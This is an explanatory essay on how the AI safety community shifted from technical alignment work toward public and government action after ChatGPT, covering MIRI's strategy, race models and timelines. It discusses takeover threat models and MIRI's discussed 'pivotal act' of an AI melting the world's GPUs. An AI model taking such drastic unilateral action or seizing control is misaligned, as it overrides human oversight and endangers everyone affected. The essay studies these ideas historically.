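# How ChatGPT's release turned the AI safety community from technical work alone towards public and government action

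## What did the AI safety community rely on before ChatGPT?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. It took shape in the 2000s around a few small institutes and internet forums, especially one called LessWrong. It shares many people with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most members expect somebody to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. For about two decades, many of them hoped mainly for a technical solution to the danger. OpenAI, an American AI company, launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A commercial race followed, and the community shifted much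 of its attention to public warnings, regulation and efforts to slow AI down.

Before ChatGPT, part of the AI safety community closely followed a technical-first strategy. It tried to prevent catastrophe mainly by having mathematicians and engineers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, and spent little effort on changing what governments or the public did. Other parts of the community never followed that strategy closely and had already worked for years on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI.

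### The case for solving alignment first

The AI safety community believed that somebody would build AGI, and that whoever built it first would shape everything that came after. Its strategy was therefore for careful people to learn to build AGI safely before careless people built it. The community thought that persuading the public or governments to stop the careless would be slow or hopeless, and might even do harm.

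The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, sketched the argument in *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013). "Friendly AI" was the institute's early name for aligned AI. He thought that superintelligence was probably inevitable unless a global catastrophe halted science first, and that once it existed, its values would override every other trend. He compared the situation to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon drift out of reach forever. People on Earth can affect those systems only through what the probe carries.

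The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested a tighter version of the argument to Muehlhauser. In this version, the future of humanity is, to a first approximation, all that matters, and it depends more on how machine intelligence unfolds than on anything else. There is therefore a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better, and Friendly AI research is the most promising such project. Muehlhauser thought this last claim was the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. The rival projects he named were research on AI strategy, better forecasting, better science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. He allowed for "many others" but did not mention regulation.

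Many in the AI safety community thought the first group to build advanced AI would determine how AI turned out because they expected "foom", their nickname for an AI repeatedly improving its own design and soon leaving every rival behind. One participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, recalled that most people who worried about AGI in the early days worried about foom. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered colleagues expecting so large a lead that a safe AI could be far less efficient than an unsafe one and still win. She was commenting on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a LessWrong post that reopened an old dispute over MIRI's plan. With rivals close behind, developers would find it much harder to accept the delays and lost performance that safety requires.

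MIRI expected a safe AI to also prevent others from building unsafe ones later, since its existence alone would not stop them. At first Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and most influential thinker, envisaged a very powerful system that would act on humanity's considered wishes. By the mid-2010s the aim had narrowed to a limited system, just capable enough for a "pivotal act", a single large task that would end the danger or at least postpone it. Taylor recalled staff discussing an AI that would melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. Such an AI would do the job of a treaty, which largely explains how people who feared extinction could take so little interest in treaties. Looking back, MIRI (2024) gave much the same explanation, saying that an international agreement was so obviously difficult to make and enforce that the institute had far more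 hope in alignment, despite the slow progress there.

Yudkowsky (2008) was already explicitly pessimistic about politics in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he contrasted "majoritarian" strategies with "local" ones. A majoritarian strategy means building a movement from nothing into a recognised force in public policy, and then defeating its opponents. He warned that this takes years, enormous effort and some luck, and that one person's whole life would not be enough. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place, and he thought local strategies were usually more plausible.

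On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI met three sceptical friends of the institute: Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and take useful action, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he reasoned that civilisation was not handling the problem and probably never would, so the mission was to "just go do it". He also had little hope of bringing a set of safety results to an AGI project decades later, because he thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

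Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more technical work safety researchers do in advance, the later in a project someone can add the results. If safety has to be included from the start, there is less technical work to do, but researchers must persuade the builders early, which takes much more outreach. On this view, MIRI had chosen the version of the problem that depended most on persuasion, while having little hope that persuasion would work. The objection holds unless the people who understand safety are also the people who build the AI.

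Before ChatGPT, the AI safety community had little evidence about whether ministers or voters would listen to its concerns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had barely tested this, because its outreach had mostly addressed technical audiences who might one day do the research.

People outside MIRI also feared that publicity might do harm. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early LessWrong essay, argued that states should cooperate, because governments might well be the first to build AGI and hostility between them would encourage recklessness. But it also warned against popularising the idea of an arms race too openly, in case this sped up the race.

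### MIRI from 2000 to 2019

Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, after Yudkowsky had concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. The turn was probably more gradual. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's design study from 2001, already described the architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates his reckoning with his earlier AI proposals to late 2002.

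From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mainly built a community. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and training in clear thinking, and it tried to establish existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) as a field of study. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, but this leaves out several years in which recruiting people came first.

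MIRI narrowed its activities in 2012 and 2013. According to its *2013 in Review*, the decision to cut outreach dates from mid-2012, when the institute entered talks to sell the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian education company. A separate organisation took over the rationality training. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would do only research, and that the research would be mathematical. It argued that more publicity might not achieve much, and that universities such as Oxford and Cambridge could provide publicity with a prestige that MIRI lacked. Mathematics could also draw in outsiders, because a mathematician can take up a precisely stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about the future. Within hours of the institute posting one draft result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on it.

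One of these problems, which MIRI called the Löbian obstacle, shows what the work was like. Suppose an AI will rewrite itself only if it can prove that its successor is trustworthy. The successor will act on whatever it can prove, so the AI must prove that anything provable in the successor's logic is true. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, shows that if a formal system (of the usual kind, strong enough for arithmetic) can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", then it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove all statements, including false ones. This means an AI cannot give blanket approval to a successor that reasons in the same system. It can approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the last.

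The work was done on a very small scale. MIRI planned workshops of four to eight people, each costing about $5,000, and set a "stretch" target of $1.7 million in donations for 2014. Even so, MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that about as much Friendly AI research was published that year as in all earlier years combined.

In 2017 MIRI changed course again and turned to engineering. Its staff began writing software to look for new foundations for AI that people could inspect and align from the outset, as an alternative to the machine learning the rest of the field was using. In late 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default, partly because it feared they would help others build more capable AI. It had already given up addressing the public, and now it had little to show other researchers either. By the end of 2020 its leaders had largely lost hope in the programme.

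### Did MIRI mean to build the AI itself?

People who were there still disagree about how literally to take "first". Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, describes it as a plan for a small group to build a world-altering AI. He thinks it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because the group would have installed its own untested moral philosophy and could never have been confident enough of having found every hidden flaw to justify switching the system on. In his view, success would also have given a handful of people power over the world that most people, if informed, would not have entrusted to them. He also blames the plan for drawing others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and for making it hard for anyone who wanted to stop or pause AI to win attention and money. He had proposed raising human intelligence first, for instance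 by embryo selection, and trying to delay serious AI projects in the meantime.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defended the plan, replying that nobody had ever presented it as good, only as less bad than the others. He argued that whoever builds superintelligence will face the same unfinished philosophy and hidden flaws, and that a slower, more democratic project would probably do no better. He also distinguished trying to build a Friendly AI from talking loudly about AI risk, and thought that if anything drew in competitors, it was the talk.

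Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that MIRI had planned to build the AI itself. From about a decade of regular contact with its researchers, he had understood the strategy as making technical progress, widening the intellectual field, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the key decisions. But other commenters on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* found a video, first hosted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky explains the institute's founding logic: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The 2013 bylaws fall somewhere between the two accounts. Muehlhauser explained that he and Yudkowsky compromised on a mission of research, raising awareness and giving advice. The mission included building the AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it wouldn't be necessary.

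Wei Dai seems to be right about the years up to roughly 2013, at least about Yudkowsky's own intentions, but the record after that is less clear. Either way, the strategy depended on somebody careful building superintelligence first. Yudkowsky has since abandoned even that idea. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, rejects the idea that it matters whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence.

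### Governance work before ChatGPT

MIRI could drop outreach because others had taken it up. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI left most outreach and most strategy research to Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute, which a group around the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had just founded. This was a division of labour within one community, and the outreach partly served the technical work. After hearing from Russell and the others, AI researchers had begun to ask what their students could work on, and MIRI wanted to have an agenda ready for them.

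Some members went into government. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Oxford institute, co-chaired the task force behind the US National AI Strategic Plan of 2016. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that advises policymakers. From about 2018, the political scientist Allan Dafoe led a research programme on AI governance at Oxford. A few people addressed the public directly. Rob Miles started a YouTube channel on AI safety in 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper began writing for the news site Vox in 2018.

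Reliance on technical work alone was strongest at MIRI and among the people who took their strategy from it. They were also the people outsiders noticed. One participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion had thought MIRI and LessWrong were at the centre of nearly everything in the community, but decided after reading the replies that this was wrong.

Before 2022, there was hardly any mass persuasion or organised push to deliberately slow risky AI development. Many members believed that a slowdown would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead. The organiser of a volunteer website that answers questions about AI safety recalled that the community's thinkers had little faith in public debate and at times discouraged broad outreach. These are memories from one forum, written after the event, but they fit what MIRI was publishing a decade earlier. Another participant had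 expected alignment to go mainstream eventually and the quality of discussion to fall when it did. Seeing no good way to improve the public argument, this person took a job at an AI company, largely to advise the people making important decisions there.

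## Was confidence in the technical plan already failing before November 2022?

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their own research about two years before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the engineering programme begun in 2017, the project he had been most excited about, had "at this point, largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He could not tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor, and some colleagues still hoped to rescue parts of it.

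One of Soares's reasons applied to every alignment researcher. He thought AGI might arrive before they had finished, so it made sense to drop a project that was moving too slowly. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the other researchers' proposals. The institute had enough money, as it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had received enough that it held no formal fundraiser that winter.

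None of this turned MIRI towards governments. It listed only technical options for its future: housing a wider range of alignment research, committing to a new approach once it found one, or carrying the old ideas forward in another form. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept looking for a better plan, supported some smaller projects, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". His best suggestion was to prepare for a miracle, by which he meant that his understanding of the problem might be wrong in some helpful way.

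### "Death with Dignity" and *AGI Ruin*

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". Despite the joking title, the pessimism was real. Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* reduced the post to three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to aim at dying with dignity.

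The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since each step doubles the odds. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can therefore still measure progress without pretending that things are better than they are.

Ladish was willing to assume the first two claims but not the third, which he found demotivating and depressing. Some other readers thought the slogan amounted to giving up. At least one instead decided to try solving alignment because the experts so plainly had no answer. People argued mostly about morale and hardly at all about politics. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was not primarily social or political. He thought that even if DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers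 would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

In June he set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 numbered points. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the field was not on course to manage even that. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but he argued that the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI would kill everyone, so they would have to get the essentials right on what he called the first critical try. In his view, almost all AI safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and another billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

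Yudkowsky also ruled out simply deciding not to build AGI. He argued that the necessary chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods, so two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned such a stop only as an exception and did not propose working for it.

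The most detailed reply came on 19 June from Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that no existing plan was likely to work without much revision. He also said the response to COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that the world would rise to a new challenge. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments before the first critical try, and that Yudkowsky was judging the difficulty of alignment largely by his own experience. Christiano argued that society had put very little total effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

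Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about politics. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI powerful enough to impose limits on everyone else's computers. Christiano replied that states would rightly see such a plan as a threat to their existence, and that anyone who preferred it to ordinary policy influence would need to be extremely confident about how governments behave. He conceded that a policy success on that scale would be unusual in history, but thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival. Yudkowsky's despair about alignment therefore did not justify giving up on governments, and given how low he put the odds of survival, even a small chance of political success deserved a serious effort.

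*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) collects the views of eight members of the team. They mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They mostly disagreed that survival required a pivotal act or the kind of written plan that Yudkowsky found missing. They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One thought that cooperation among Western companies was feasible and might be enough on its own to buy time.

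It is hard to say how far these exchanges changed the wider community's mind. *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky*, which shared Christiano's reply with effective altruists, agreed with Christiano but credited Yudkowsky's rhetoric with drawing attention to the subject. The two men's forecasts have not since settled their disagreement. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged Christiano's forecasts more accurate, though not by a huge margin, but recalled that he had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

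### Timelines shortened before the launch

The technical plan also suffered because people came to expect AGI sooner, which left less time for research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many in the community read, reported her results in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

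Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had also noticed that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning field. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported the change to effective altruists on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release.

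Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved faster. One question was when "weakly general AI" would arrive, meaning a single system that could pass a kind of Turing test, do well on the American university entrance exam and play video games. By 19 April 2022 the forecast was 2033, according to the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). An update later added to the post's title gave the year as 2029.

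Effective altruists were already trying to explain the change a week earlier, in a discussion called *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). One participant suspected that hype around several new papers and panic on LessWrong had drawn a lot of attention to the question, and could not tell whether forecasters had revised their estimates carefully or followed the crowd. Basil Halperin asked whether the earlier forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined them.

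The turning point may have come even earlier. Commenters on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong thread from March 2023, placed it around December 2021. One could not explain the timing, because the most impressive models of the period appeared only in the following months. Another fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found that the predicted arrival of AGI moved 16 years closer each year, which would put it on 31 October 2023. The slope gives some idea of how fast opinion was moving, though the date is not a serious prediction.

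Machine-learning researchers in general hardly changed their timelines. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) cited two surveys of them, with median dates of 2061 and 2059. The rapid shift towards shorter timelines in 2022 seems to have happened mostly within the AI safety community and among forecasters who followed the same news.

Shorter timelines alone did not favour politics, because building a political movement also takes years, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2008. Somebody who expects AGI by 2030 may conclude that there is no time for either technical research or politics. But if research is likely to finish a few years too late, delaying AGI by a few years becomes very valuable.

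### Why people dismissed a slowdown

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT cannot have prompted much of the essay, because she had been discussing the subject with people for "the past many months" and most of the essay answers objections she had collected along the way. It seemed to her that the people she argued with in person had been coming to agree with her.

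A few others had raised the topic too. Grace agreed with lc, a LessWrong writer, that it had been close to taboo. In August the DeepMind alignment team had put work on cooperating to avoid unaligned AGI at the top of a list of possible next steps. They suggested governing access to computing power, setting norms about what to publish, and demonstrating misalignment to others.

Alexander had gathered the main reasons against a slowdown in an earlier blog post. One was that a slowdown would let reckless developers take the lead, because the community had most influence in the United States and over the most careful companies. Avoiding this would take worldwide coordination, which looked extremely difficult. Another was that campaigning against AI companies would betray friends there whose goodwill mattered for safety. Steven Byrnes, who would later defend MIRI's old plan, predicted that regulation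 would fail because everybody likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies.

Grace had heard many other objections to slowing AI down. Some people thought a delay would gain only a few years of life, that it was hopeless to try to persuade even AI professors, or that regulators were too ignorant to write useful rules. Others thought faster progress was safer, because it would be smoother or because safety research works best on systems close to the dangerous ones. She also suspected that some people had less admirable reasons, such as hoping for a utopia within their own lifetimes, not wanting to sound like Luddites, or associating "slow down AI" with sabotage and terrorism.

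Her first answer was that societies restrain valuable technologies all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Hardly anyone clones or genetically edits humans, even without an explicit international agreement, and the scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison. The economic incentive to develop a useful invention is also not as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

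These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is possible with AI, because none of the three promised a government a decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons did, and several states built them. Grace counted nuclear non-proliferation as a success for coordination, and it has kept the number of nuclear states small. But that would not reassure anyone who thinks a single misaligned superintelligence, built anywhere, is enough to kill everybody.

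Her second answer was that people had applied a double standard. The community was enthusiastic about making an enormous effort on alignment when it looked enormously difficult, but dropped the idea of slowing AI down when that looked difficult. If Yudkowsky had treated the obstacles to alignment the same way in 2005, she wrote, he would have gone home and there would be no AI safety community. She found it far from obvious that persuading people to hold back was any harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world, and doing so before anybody built an unsafe one.

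### Does a race force everyone to run?

Grace also challenged the argument from the race itself, using a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. An ordinary arms race has only these payoffs. In the other versions, building also risks destroying everything, which would cost each side its ten units. The table shows the payoffs to one side.

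| | Arms race | Building means certain doom | Building means a 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In an arms race, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, but never if doom is certain. At a 50% chance of doom, each side does best by copying its rival, so two sides that can reassure each other have good reason to stop. People who saw AI as an arms race had assumed the first case applied without checking whether they believed it.

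The result depends heavily on the numbers, which Grace admitted she had made up. With these payoffs, building is always best if the chance of doom is below 45%. She reported that the median machine-learning researcher put the risk of extinction at between 5% and 10%, well within the range where the game is an arms race. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the typical researcher is close to the point where holding back makes sense, provided the other side does too. The main dispute is therefore over how much worse extinction would be than a rival's victory. Someone who thinks rule by a hostile government would be almost as bad will still want to race.

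Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave perhaps the best reasons to doubt that a slowdown would help even if people could achieve one. He argued that chips get cheaper and methods improve while developers wait, so whoever resumes can advance much faster than before, and a misaligned system could take over more easily. He also expected restrictions to fall on companies that openly say they are building AGI and employ safety teams, while their rivals would claim to be making ordinary software tools and carry on.

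Both problems depend on how governments design the restrictions. A rule based on the computing power used in training would cover a company whatever it called its product, and limits on the production and sale of chips, which Grace had suggested, would make the later leap smaller. Neither would stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. To the charge that regulation would be ignorant, Grace replied that regulators need little understanding of an activity only to slow it down, since clumsy rules often do so. That is probably true of AI as a whole, but it does not address Shah's worry about which companies the rules would slow.

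Grace's claim that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard" was weaker. Her evidence included chats with taxi drivers and with a make-up artist who was already alarmed about AI. One reader replied that friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Nobody had yet tried to convince people on a large scale. Grace was unsure whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, and leaned only tentatively towards yes. She made a stronger case that the community had rejected slowdowns as a category without thinking about them.

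### Hendrycks moves to outreach

In 2022, at least one prominent researcher, Dan Hendrycks, started doing "substantially less technical work". Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, put the time into outreach and introductory writing because he expected a surge of interest in AI. He described the change in the LessWrong thread *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*

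He gave two reasons for expecting it. He had long thought Google would start to see AI as a mortal threat to its search engine once language models scored well enough on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test he had helped create. He expected them to reach that level in 2023. He had also met many well-connected people at a rich person's party before ChatGPT came out, and they were becoming much more anxious about AI.

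That year he ran a competition for arguments about AI risk and learned that he could not rely on the community to write them. He wrote a guide to help AI researchers analyse how their work affects extinction risk, but later thought he had released it about a year too early. In the summer and autumn he worked on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which explains to a lay audience how AIs might displace people. He held the finished paper back for months so that he could publish it when OpenAI released GPT-4, its next major model. He also began a textbook, because he thought people could become experts on extinction risk from AI only by living in Berkeley.

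Hendrycks wrote this account in 2023, when he had reason to claim he had seen the change coming, but much of the work dates from 2022. He was preparing for a commercial race and a surge of public attention, and by his reasoning both would have come at about the same time without ChatGPT. Few others had prepared. Even the participant in that thread who had long expected alignment to go mainstream was surprised by how suddenly it did. This person had assumed the community would ask for stronger measures gradually, as it convinced more people, and later wished it had had some "huge asks" ready.

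## Why did ChatGPT and the race that followed make technical work look insufficient?

Hendrycks had expected Google to start seeing language models as a mortal threat in 2023. Google did so within about three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had planned a low-key "research preview" of a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, a model that many of its customers already used. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that the chatbot had more than a million users six days after the launch. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet product growing faster.

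### The race from December 2022 to March 2023

Google's management declared a "code red", as Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* on 21 December. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT, and its own researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT. It had held back largely for commercial reasons. Chatbots invent facts and can produce hate speech, which might damage the brand, and a direct answer gives people less reason to click on the advertisements that brought in most of Google's revenue. Google now reassigned teams, including some from its Trust and Safety department, to build AI products in time for a conference in May.

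In January, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI that Fortune (2023) put at $10 billion. On 7 February it launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" (Michigan Public, 2023), and Bove (2023) described him as welcoming the contest with Google.

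Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. One of the answers Google showed was wrong, and its parent company lost $100 billion in market value in a single day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude. Google began letting the public try Bard a week later. By the first anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Meta and Amazon were also in the race and Apple was noticeably behind, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023).

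OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were already competing before ChatGPT's launch, but the launch brought in much larger companies with established businesses to defend. On LessWrong, *OpenAI/Microsoft announce “next generation language model” integrated into Bing/Edge* described Microsoft's attitude as aggressive and aimed directly at racing with Google, and said this seemed "kind of bad".

### The argument from racing

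On 11 December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, debated alignment with Paul Christiano. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought AGI developers were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard, and there was little time. The pause letter of March 2023 also described an "out-of-control race".

The argument has four premises. A race leaves less time for research before AGI arrives. Companies in a race drop safety measures that take time or money. A safety method prevents disaster only if every leading developer adopts it. And no company can safely stop alone. If all four are true, researchers could solve alignment and people could still die because some developer did not wait for the solution or would not pay for it.

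### How much time does a race take away?

The launch itself probably left researchers only slightly less time before AGI. Christiano guessed in early 2023 that without it AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Oliver Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does. Both figures are small compared with the roughly ten years Cotra had cut from her median forecast before the launch.

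A race could do far more harm at the end than at the start. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. With a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months. Safety knowledge builds up each month, and a year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. The modelled chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the common rule.

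Gan also estimated what would happen without the slowdown if every company put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. This estimate depends heavily on an assumption that five times the computing power speeds up safety learning by only about 60%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He presents the results as illustrations.

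Delay helps only if researchers use the extra months to learn something. In a version of the model with no safety learning and a constant danger from existing systems, delay makes things worse because people live with risky AI for longer. Christiano expected most of the effective safety work to come once researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. On that view, months lost shortly before AGI matter far more than the weeks lost in 2022. Gan's figures support this, with three quarters of the danger falling in the last three months of the race.

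### Safety measures that cost time or money

In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the company from releasing a chatbot because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Both companies released their chatbots anyway, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

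These reviewers were worried about falsehoods and disinformation, but the argument from racing depends on companies being just as hasty with safeguards against catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to treat the two kinds of risk separately. For many types of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety, because a safer product is often a better one. The paper does not extend this reasoning to catastrophic risks, and finds that AI companies are neglecting them. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, but they cannot tell from using it whether its successor would escape human control.

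According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. A company that delays a model for further tests still risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled the logic of such a race nine years before ChatGPT. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

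Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But if it was going to win anyway, it has also raised the chance of disaster by ε, which gives an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

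s × e / μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They choose less safety when there are more teams or the teams are more hostile to each other. They choose more safety as μ rises, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners helps a team little. The report's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
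|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how close a rival is makes things worse here, because a leader that sees one close behind cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

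Technical work can still help in this model. A method that halves the speed a team loses by being safe has the same effect as doubling μ. With five fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk disappears once complete safety slows a team by only a fifth as much as before. The model therefore supports research into safety methods that slow teams down less, but teams will not use a method that loses them the lead.

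Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar result with a newer model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Restricting companies' resources does not always help in this model. When there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can make the race safer because they can invest in both speed and safety.

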